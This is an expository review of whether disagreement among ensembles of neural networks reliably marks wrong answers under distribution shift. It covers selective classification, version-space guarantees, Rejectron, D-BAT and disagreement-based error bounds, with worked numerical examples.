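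In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct judgement. When Gorbett and colleagues tested the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and they could prove with their method, without labels, that at least 11% were. The method is least informative about models that rarely contradict themselves. If two such models share a mistaken belief, both will accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the count will be zero.

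## Does disagreement single out the wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs?

The disagreement rate over a whole dataset can match the error rate even when many disputed answers are right and many agreed ones are wrong. Disagreement identifies individual mistakes only if it occurs on the particular inputs the networks get wrong. The usual reason to expect this is that training constrains networks only near the training examples, so networks trained with different random seeds should agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones.

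Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that demonstrations of this idea tend to use toy data with few dimensions. Networks can also agree on inputs unlike their training data. If they learned the same rule from the same photographs, they may all make the same mistake on a new one, such as labeling a cow on a beach as a camel.

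### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish between two kinds of unfamiliar input. A shifted input, such as a blurred photograph of a cat, still belongs to one of the classes the network knows. An input from a completely different dataset, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, belongs to none of them. Every answer to the letter is wrong, so detecting that the input is unfamiliar is enough to flag the mistake. But many answers to blurred photographs are still right, so disagreement is useful there only if it is more common on the wrong answers.

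Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 familiar pictures and 80 of 100 blurred ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags all the blurred pictures. It catches 20 of the 25 errors, but the other 80 pictures it flags were classified correctly. A perfect detector of errors flags only the 25 errors. It misses 80 of the blurred pictures, so it would look poor as a detector of blur. Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence of success at detecting errors, and vice versa.

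### Scoring a single input

The simplest score is vote disagreement, the share of pairs of members whose top answers differ. Variance also takes account of the probabilities: for each class, compute the variance of the members' probabilities, then add up the results. A third score, mutual information, uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, so it is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Then

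mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The table applies these scores to three invented pictures, each with two members choosing between "cat" and "dog".

| Members | A's probability of "cat" | B's probability of "cat" | Top answers | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
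| Confident, conflicting | 95% | 5% | Differ | 0.405 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Uncertain, agreeing | 51% | 51% | Match | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Uncertain, conflicting | 51% | 49% | Differ | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The ensemble's average prediction is equally uncertain in all three cases. Mutual information is large only in the first, where each member is sure of a different answer. Many researchers interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. They interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself.

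The second member reveals a hidden problem only in the first case, where A is 95% confident and nobody looking at A alone would suspect a mistake. In the other two cases, A's confidence of 51% is already a warning. The value of disagreement therefore depends on how many errors resemble the first case.

### The early evidence

The first results looked good. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to ensembles trained on digits, photographs of objects to ensembles trained on house numbers, and other ImageNet pictures to ensembles trained on dogs. The ensembles' predictions on the unknown classes became more uncertain as members were added. On a mixture of digits and letters, high confidence was a much better sign of a right answer with an ensemble than with Monte Carlo dropout, which produces varied predictions by randomly switching off units in one network.

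Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on pictures, text and advertising data. They distorted pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Ensembles were the most accurate and, under strong distortion, the best calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Adjusting a single network's confidence using familiar held-out examples worked well for familiar inputs and small shifts, but much less well for large shifts. Every method's uncertainty estimates, including those from ensembles, got worse as the shift grew.

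These results don't show that disagreement was responsible, because most of them concern the ensemble's average prediction, which is equally uncertain in all three rows of the table. An ensemble could do better simply because averaging improves its predictions.

### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Abe and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σp², which is small when one class has most of the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then equals the variance plus the members' average uncertainty. This sum is 0.405 + 0.095 = 0.5 in the first row of the table and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the second.

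One study tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each made up of five networks. For shifted data, it used CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and artificially distorted pictures. As expected, the variance among the networks' predictions tended to be higher on shifted data than on familiar data.

Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted inputs on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The variance was nearly the same for both, and any differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. If unfamiliarity itself caused disagreement, the variance should have been higher on the shifted inputs. The overall variance is higher on shifted data because individual networks are unsure about more of those pictures.

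One network's uncertainty already accounts for most of the rise in disagreement, which is a serious problem for the original argument. Abe and colleagues show that the argument still holds for exact Bayesian inference, which weights all possible models by how well they explain the data. Its variance is higher on unfamiliar inputs even after this correction. Ensembles of ordinary networks approximate it poorly in this respect.

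The test only compares familiar inputs with shifted ones, though, so it doesn't show whether, among inputs with equal uncertainty, the networks disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones.

### One larger network

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of a similar type. The two had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each picture, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18.

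The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on shifted ones. These correlations are about what one would expect from comparing two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. An ensemble's variance is its expected improvement over its average member, so disagreement seems mostly to mark the pictures on which any better network would improve.

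Ensembles had no special advantage in accuracy on shifted data. Across 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. This was also true of ensembles that combined different architectures.

Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to rule out size as an explanation, because doubling the number of filters in single networks brought no improvement under medium or strong shifts. The two results are compatible because the doubled networks were less accurate than the ensembles, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched ensemble accuracy. Abe and colleagues accept that such a network isn't always easy to find and train, so an ensemble can still be the more convenient way to get the same benefit.

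### Why averaging still helps

Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks, which is odd if disagreement adds so little. Xia and Bouganis tested detection with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They used nine sets of unfamiliar images, including other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. The table shows the average AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

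| Score | Networks | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | One | 0.860 |
| Mutual information | Five | 0.835 |
| Average entropy | Five | 0.881 |
| Entropy of the average | Five | 0.882 |
| Energy | One | 0.886 |
| Average energy | Five | 0.902 |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than entropy from a single network. The gap was large on iNaturalist, the set of plants and animals, at 0.820 against 0.896. Xia and Bouganis explain that the unfamiliar images made each network uncertain, and networks that are each uncertain can't disagree much. These images resemble the cases in the second and third rows of the earlier table, where mutual information is close to zero.

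The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained network gave confident answers to them. Mutual information was the best of the entropy-based scores there, probably because the members were confident enough to contradict one another. So disagreement can help with the errors that confidence misses, but these errors seem to be a minority unless someone selects for them.

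Xia and Bouganis have a simpler explanation of why ensembles work. Each network's entropy can be used to sort inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, and different networks make some different mistakes. Averaging the scores cancels some of these mistakes, just as averaging predictions does. If this is right, averaging should improve other scores too. They tried energy, −log Σ exp(v), where v are a network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Averaging improved energy too, and a single network's energy did slightly better than the entropy of all five networks.

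The members in that experiment differed only in their seeds. *COOkeD* (2025) combines different kinds of classifier, including one based on CLIP that needs no training on the task. Averaging the classifiers' confidences was consistently the worst way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which the paper attributes to the loss of information about disagreement. Disagreement may therefore be more informative when the members were built differently, which is consistent with such models sharing fewer errors.

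### Why disagreement can shrink as models grow

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member averages the predictions of M independent networks, so its variance is only 1/M that of a single network. The members' predictions therefore become more alike as M grows, and with very large M, the disagreement between them vanishes. The networks inside each member still disagree just as much however large M is, but this doesn't show in the members' averaged predictions.

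Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a large network. Its layers add up signals from many units, so it may act like an ensemble that averages the answers of smaller networks. Two copies trained from different seeds would then agree closely, even on inputs where the smaller networks inside each copy disagree.

The first part of this account is well supported. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them decreased for pictures of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the networks. It also became somewhat less useful for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures.

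The evidence about single large networks is less direct. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small digit classifiers at several widths. Mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. It still became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, which is possible because a score can shrink on all inputs without changing how it ranks them. Kirsch cites another study in which detection got much worse as networks trained on CIFAR-10 became wider.

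Kirsch also looked for the hidden ensemble inside one wide digit classifier. He trained ten masks, each selecting part of the network's weights, to differ from each other and to give accurate sub-networks. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This shows that a wide network contains varied sub-networks, but not that the full network works by averaging them, because the search was designed to find them. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

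Other mechanisms can also lead networks to similar predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process linked data such as molecules and roads. Networks trained from different seeds gave nearly the same predictions. In classification tasks, an ensemble of five assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. The benefit was no larger on shifted data. Vieira and colleagues link the lack of diversity to the way these networks repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, which smooths out differences.

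Larger models disagree less but also make fewer errors, so their disagreement does not necessarily become less useful. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared the two declines in models that predict the next piece of a text. They split the ensemble members' avoidable loss into a part that combining the members removes, which measures their disagreement, and a part that they share, which remains. According to their fitted curves, making the models ten times larger reduces the disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the shared part by 32% to 53%.

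Disagreement thus accounts for a growing share of the models' errors, even though it shrinks. The size of this trend is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. The trend still counts against the view that disagreement must become useless in large models.

### What disagreement adds to a pretrained model's confidence

*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same valley of the loss landscape, which limits their diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this effect by splitting training runs partway through. Sharing the first half of training removed about 63% of the disagreement between fully separate runs. LoRA, which trains only small add-ons to a shared model, reduced disagreement by a factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the weights.

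For pretrained image classifiers, averaging several fine-tuned copies still helps somewhat, but there is little sign that their disagreement is the reason. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, fine-tuned DINO, a pretrained vision model, on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.766 for one model's confidence and 0.792 for the confidence of four separately fine-tuned copies. An ensemble whose members only rescale parts of the same pretrained weights reached 0.816, with almost the same accuracy as the four copies. Its members disagreed much less, as measured by mutual information, so more disagreement can't explain why it did better.

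The gain is even smaller for finding wrong answers on familiar inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested ensembles of five output layers on top of a shared network. Their average confidence had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single output layer. This is a hard test for ensembles because the members share nearly everything. The paper also compared predictions for altered views of each picture. Averaging confidence over the views beat ordinary confidence in one group of models (0.939 against 0.920), but no other consistency-based score did.

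Using different pretrained models doesn't guarantee more useful disagreement. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), any two of six models with different architectures gave the same answer on 95% to 98% of brain scans. All six were wrong on 3.25% of the scans, and the most accurate combination of them was wrong on 4.25%. At most about a quarter of that combination's errors were on scans that at least one of the six models got right.

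Disagreement has a clearer advantage in text prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth to test which score best showed where a weaker model lacked knowledge. Among the larger models they tested, disagreement did better than a single model's entropy, probably because many sentences have several good continuations. In those cases, a well-trained model will have high entropy even when it isn't missing any knowledge, but other well-trained models will give similar probabilities, so disagreement stays low. However, the stronger model's own gaps in knowledge affect the test, which also measures missing knowledge about the next word rather than wrong answers to questions.

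Disagreement can also fall when errors rise. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested models that predict how a simulated robot's pushes will move a T-shaped block. Three predictors used features from the same pretrained image network, whose weights stayed fixed. When they predicted one step ahead under familiar conditions, their disagreement was useful for identifying the worst quarter of errors, with an AUROC of 0.80.

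When the researchers then made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. The predictors' errors changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor, so they barely used the block's past motion. The information was available, since a separate classifier could partly distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one using the same features. But the floor had never varied during training, and the current frame and the robot's action had usually been enough to predict the next frame.

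Training more predictors from new seeds probably wouldn't help, because they would have the same blind spot. The experiment covers only one task and three lightly trained predictors, although the original, fully trained model made just as little use of motion. Comparing each prediction with the frame that followed did reveal the change, because the difference between them roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But a planner needs the warning before the robot acts, and this check works only afterward.

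## When does agreement guarantee a correct answer?

The three robot predictors missed the slippery floor because they barely used the block's motion. A predictor that relied on motion could also have fitted the training data, and its answer might have exposed the mistake. Even when a few networks agree, other rules that fit the same data could give a different answer.

Agreement guarantees a correct answer when the correct rule is among those that agree. If a list of candidate rules includes the correct one and the training labels are right, crossing out every rule that gets a training example wrong leaves the correct rule on the list. Computer scientists call the set of remaining rules the version space. If all of them give the same answer to a new input, that answer must be right, because the correct rule is one of them. This holds even if the rules don't err independently.

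### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers and every candidate rule is a threshold, giving "no" below it and "yes" from it upwards. The training examples 2 and 3 are labelled "no", and 7 and 9 are labelled "yes". The threshold must then be above 3 and no higher than 7. All such rules give "no" up to 3 and "yes" from 7, so those answers are certain. Between 3 and 7 the answer depends on the threshold, so a system that must never be wrong has to abstain there. More examples narrow the gap. With 99 examples drawn uniformly at random, the gap averages about 2% of the range.

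The guarantee fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only for numbers from 7 to 12. This rule fits all four examples, but it isn't a threshold. Every threshold that fits the examples wrongly answers "yes" to 15.

A wrong label can also make the remaining thresholds agree on a wrong answer. If the true threshold is 8 and someone has mislabelled the 7 as "yes", the remaining thresholds still lie between 3 and 7. They all classify 7.5 as "yes", which is wrong, and nothing in the data looks inconsistent.

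The argument also requires every remaining rule to agree, but an ensemble contains only a few of them. Suppose five training runs all put the threshold near the middle of the gap, between 4.8 and 5.2. They agree on "no" for 4 and "yes" for 6, but one of those answers would be wrong if the true threshold were 3.5 or 6.5. Two rules with thresholds just above 3 and at 7 would be a better check than these five, because they disagree on every input that the data leave unsettled.

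### The price of certainty

In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a strategy that answers an input when all the candidate rules that fit the training data agree on it, and declines otherwise. It never makes an error, provided that the correct rule is among the candidates and the labels are right. They also worked out how often it has to abstain.

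No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more inputs. Suppose another strategy answers "yes" to an input on which two rules that fit the training data disagree. The rule that answers "no" could be the correct one. The training data would be the same in that case, so the strategy would still answer "yes" and be wrong.

If the list of candidates is finite, the strategy answers most inputs once there is enough data. With m training examples, the share of inputs it answers is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

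1 − (0.69 × number of candidate rules + ln(1/δ)) / m

The new inputs must come from the same source as the training data. With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the system answers at least 93% of inputs, all correctly. If it instead picked any rule that fits the examples and always answered, the standard bound would limit its error rate to about 0.12%. Guaranteeing that every answer is correct can therefore require abstaining on far more inputs than the system would otherwise get wrong.

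The number of abstentions can grow in proportion to the number of rules, whereas the ordinary error bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this difference is unavoidable for some lists of rules. Suppose each of the 1,000 rules answers "yes" to one input of its own and "no" to everything else. A training example labelled "no" then eliminates at most one rule, so eliminating them all takes very many examples. A neural network with 1,000 weights, each limited to two values, could represent up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the formula would give no useful guarantee for any dataset that people could collect.

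With infinitely many rules, the system may have to abstain on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the candidate rules are straight lines and the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each class. A new point on an arc always sticks out slightly beyond the line between its neighbours, so some straight line can separate it from them and put it in the other class. The system therefore answers no new inputs, however many examples it has. An ordinary classifier would do well on the same data, since a line fitted to many examples misclassifies very few new points. The arcs are a deliberately bad case, and the results are better when the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds. The share of inputs the system is guaranteed to answer then approaches 100% as the data grow, although the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

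El-Yaniv and Wiener check whether all the rules agree without listing them. They add the new input to the training data with the label "yes" and search for a rule that fits everything, then do the same with "no". If both searches succeed, the system abstains. If only one succeeds, its label is the answer. Known algorithms do both searches quickly for straight-line rules. But a large neural network can usually fit either label, so this test would make it abstain on almost everything.

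The strategy also fails when labels are noisy, because the correct rule may no longer fit the training data, and there may be no rule that does. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to this case. Under a condition on the errors of the candidate rules, a system that may abstain can match the best candidate whenever it answers, and it abstains less often as the training data grow. This guarantee is weaker, since the best rule can itself be wrong. It is also hard to achieve in practice, because finding the rule with the fewest training errors can take an impractical amount of computation, so they used an approximation.

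### A guarantee for unfamiliar inputs

If the correct rule stays the same, the argument for zero errors also works on inputs from a new source, but the system may abstain on all of them. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) accept a few errors in return for more answers. They also let the system see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer.

A system can abstain less often if it has the test inputs in advance and is allowed a few errors. Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it, and all the training examples are labelled "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, so a system that must never be wrong has to abstain in every gap. A system that has the test inputs in advance needs to abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, five test inputs, and can answer "no" everywhere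 else. The true interval lies within a single gap, so this system makes at most five errors.

Their method for two-class problems, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of rule:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Search for another rule that gives the same answers on the training examples but disagrees with the classifier on as many test inputs as possible.
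3. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree. Then repeat step 2 on the test inputs that remain.
4. If no rule disagrees on more than ε, stop and use the classifier's answers for the remaining inputs.

The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains many copies of the training examples, so that the new rule has to fit them, and one copy of each remaining test input, labeled with the opposite of the classifier's answer.

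This works because the correct rule fits the training examples, so the search could have chosen it. If the classifier were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs that it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with it on all of those errors, and the search would not have stopped. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

The method must also avoid abstaining on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs it gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects are both at most

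√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the list of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for straight lines in a plane. When δ = 1%, the limit for intervals is 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. If d is 1,000, the limit with a million examples is about 20%, and large neural networks usually have a much larger d.

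This guarantee holds for any test inputs, even those chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier and the method. But it doesn't limit abstentions on unfamiliar inputs, so the system may abstain on all of them. It also needs more data than ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some lists of rules, no method can make the limit shrink faster than √(d/n). Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, compared with about ten times for an ordinary classifier on familiar inputs.

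Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of needless abstention both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight handwritten lower-case letters. For one test set, they found an example of each letter that their classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. A single copy looks normal, but thousands of them are suspicious. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain using only the training data, couldn't detect this and got the copies wrong. The other test set included capital letters. A much simplified version of the researchers' method, which trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both errors and needless abstentions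 low on both sets. The experiment therefore supports looking at the test inputs but doesn't test the full method's repeated search for a rule that disagrees.

### Asking for help when plausible models differ

A system that can't abstain may be able to ask someone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a program that imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to them. The program gives each candidate model of the demonstrator a weight, which it raises or lowers according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's actions. It doesn't rule out a model over a single surprising action, because the demonstrator may act partly at random.

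At each step, the program uses only the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The program takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose two plausible models predict what a driver will do at a junction. One gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and requests help the remaining 20%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never request help.

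Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the starting weight of the correct model, that model always remains plausible. While it does, the program is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action, so events that would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the program. This matters where a mistake can't be undone by starting again, because earlier theory on imitation assumed that it could. However, making an event a million times rarer for the demonstrator lowers the limit on its probability under the program by a much smaller factor.

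In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, the program imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the program asked for help 487 times on average. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none left in any of 20 runs.

The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and in the toy example with equal starting weights, that limit is above 10⁵⁰, so the program could ask at every step without coming near it. Cohen and colleagues say the main weakness is the assumption that the correct model is on the list, which they consider unrealistic in many settings. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it.

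### Training a network to disagree

All three guarantees depend on checking every rule that fits the data, checking every plausible one, or searching among them for a rule that disagrees. An ordinary ensemble does none of these, and its members tend to learn the same simple features. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) warn that networks may use only the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicts the labels just as well. In the earlier example of cows and camels, every network may rely on the background, although a rule based on the animal's shape would also fit the training photographs.

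Their method, D-BAT, trains one network normally and then trains another to disagree with it. The second network needs the labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from a new source. For two classes, its training loss is

error on the training data + α × agreement on the unlabelled inputs

where α sets how much disagreement matters and agreement is −log of the probability that the networks would give different answers if each picked one at random according to its stated probabilities. Suppose the first network is 99% sure that a cow on a beach is a camel. If the second is equally sure, the agreement penalty is 3.9. If the second is 99% sure that it is a cow, the penalty is only 0.02. A network that looks at the background can't lower the penalty without getting training photographs wrong, but a network that looks at the animal's shape can.

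Unlike the diversity rewards described earlier, D-BAT asks for disagreement only where the correct answers are unknown.

The method uses much the same logic as Rejectron. If some rule is right on both the training data and the new inputs, the first network can't be wrong on more of the new inputs than the largest number on which a rule that fits the training data could disagree with it. The second network is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most. DivDis, a parallel method that Pagliardini and colleagues compare with their own, instead trains networks so that knowing one network's answers on the new inputs helps as little as possible in predicting another's.

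Both methods depend on the choice of unlabelled inputs. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background give different answers for photographs of cows on beaches, but the same answers for cows on grass. If the unlabelled photographs all show cows on grass, the training will push the second network towards some less sensible rule that gets ordinary cows wrong. Even with suitable inputs, the disagreement doesn't show which network is right. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest averaging the networks' predictions, which makes the result uncertain where they differ, or using a few labelled examples from the new source to choose between the networks.

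### Disagreeing only on what is new

Unlabelled data often contain a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a network that disagrees on all of them produces too many false alarms. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, found a simple way to limit the disagreement. They have in mind a hospital that classifies X-rays automatically and checks each week's images for signs of a new disease. Their method works as follows:

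1. Start with a network already trained on the known classes, and collect a batch of unlabelled images.
2. For each member of the ensemble, pick a known class at random and give every image in the batch that label. One member might learn to call them all "pneumonia" and another to call them all "healthy".
3. Train each member further on the correctly labelled data together with the falsely labelled batch.
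4. Stop when accuracy on held-out images of the known classes is at its highest.

The early stop in step 4 is essential because without it the members would learn the false labels on familiar images as well as new ones. A familiar image with a false label conflicts with many similar, correctly labeled training images, so a network takes a long time to learn the false label. An image of a new disease conflicts with much less of the training data, so the network learns its label quickly. If training stops in between, the members still agree on familiar images but give different answers on new ones. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping point exists for simple two-layer networks when the data form well-separated clusters.

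This resembles the test in which El-Yaniv and Wiener try to fit an input with either label. A large network can eventually fit any label, so the useful measure is how easily it fits each one.

The table shows how well disagreement separated new classes from known ones. The researchers used three networks, compared with five for the ordinary ensembles.

| Known classes | New classes | AUROC, ordinary ensemble | AUROC, trained to disagree |
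|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers 0–4 | House numbers 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Five classes of CIFAR-10 | The other five | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 50 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The method's average AUROC on a collection of medical images was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. The results don't show whether it also finds wrong answers within the known classes.

The method needs an unlabelled batch that already contains some images of the new class. In the main experiments, half of the batch was new, although the method also worked with a range of smaller shares. Țifrea and colleagues note that it isn't suitable for very rare cases or real-time warnings. In the hospital example, it might detect an outbreak at the end of the week but couldn't warn a doctor about the first patient.

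### Disagreement without a separate dataset

Suitable unlabelled data is hard to choose for a collection as broad as ImageNet, so Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) use no extra data in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They train several networks together and reward them for disagreeing on the training examples that are hardest for the ensemble. To save computation, they compare only one random pair of networks at a time and train only the last two layers of a large pretrained model.

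Averaging the outputs of five such networks gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes as drawings, cartoons and other renditions, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary ensemble. On ordinary photographs the two were nearly equal, at 85.3% and 85.4%. D-BAT reached 45.2% on ImageNet-R and DivDis 41.8%, even though both had used unlabelled ImageNet-R pictures in training. The test may be unfair to D-BAT, because Rubinstein and colleagues trained all its networks at once, while Pagliardini and colleagues had switched to training them one after another after finding simultaneous training unstable.

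The results for detecting unfamiliar pictures show that an ensemble's members can disagree too much. Rubinstein and colleagues score a picture by adding up the highest probability that any member gives each class, which roughly counts the ensemble's different answers. This score had an AUROC of 0.894 for telling heavily distorted pictures from ordinary ones, compared with 0.835 for the average confidence of an ordinary ensemble. But the ensemble that achieved this was only 1.0% accurate on ordinary photographs. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every picture, familiar or not, so a rule that flagged any disagreement would have flagged nearly all of them.

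A less extreme version detected pictures from unknown classes better than an ordinary ensemble (0.941 against 0.911 on one collection), but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs (82.9% against 85.5%). The lower accuracy is unsurprising, because networks that disagree on a hard training example can't all match its known label.

### Turning the search into a limit on errors

A search for disagreement can also help estimate how often one classifier is wrong on a new source. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on the original source and disagree with it on unlabelled inputs from the new one. The disagreement discrepancy is

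disagreement rate on the new source − disagreement rate on the original source

If the critic were always right, its disagreement rates would be the classifier's error rates, so the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in error. The correct rule is unknown, but nobody chose it to make the classifier look bad, whereas the critic's training has precisely that aim. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the correct rule's. It follows that

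error on the new source ≤ error on the original source + the critic's discrepancy + an allowance for limited samples

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of the original inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the original inputs and 30% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 28 percentage points, so the error on the new inputs is at most 33% plus the allowance. With 10,000 inputs from each source and a 1% chance that the samples are misleading, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points.

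This assumption is weaker than the one behind the earlier guarantees because the critic doesn't have to be able to learn the correct rule. It is still an assumption about the unknown labels, and Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from the effects of sampling. The argument replaces the claim that the error is below this limit with one that is easier to judge: that a critic trained to disagree with the model can do so at least as much as the correct labels do.

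They used 11 collections of images to test the limit when the source of the images changes. The critic was a simple linear model that used either the classifier's internal features or only its final outputs. The table leaves out classifiers trained in a way that undermines the method; these classifiers are discussed below. The last row shows the best of four methods that estimate error from confidence.

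| Method | Average distance from the true error | How often the true error was within the predicted one |
|---|---|---|
| Critic uses internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic uses final outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic uses final outputs, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Best confidence-based estimate | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The confidence-based estimate was closest on average but usually too optimistic. The limits were much safer, but a limit 28 points too high may be little help in deciding whether to use a classifier. None of these figures shows which answers are wrong.

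### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a rule that fits the training data but disagrees with a classifier on a new input, the data alone don't determine the answer for that input. The classifier may still be right, and the new rule may be absurd. Such rules nearly always exist for a flexible network, so useful methods restrict the search by stopping it early or allowing only simple rules.

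A failed search for a disagreeing rule is stronger evidence when the search is more thorough. For straight-line rules, the test with both labels is complete. If no line fits the data with the new input labelled "no", then "yes" is the right answer, as long as the correct rule is a straight line and the training labels are correct. Rejectron's guarantee likewise assumes that each search finds the best possible rule. Nobody can search all the rules that a large network could represent, so a search that finds no disagreement may have missed a rule that disagrees.

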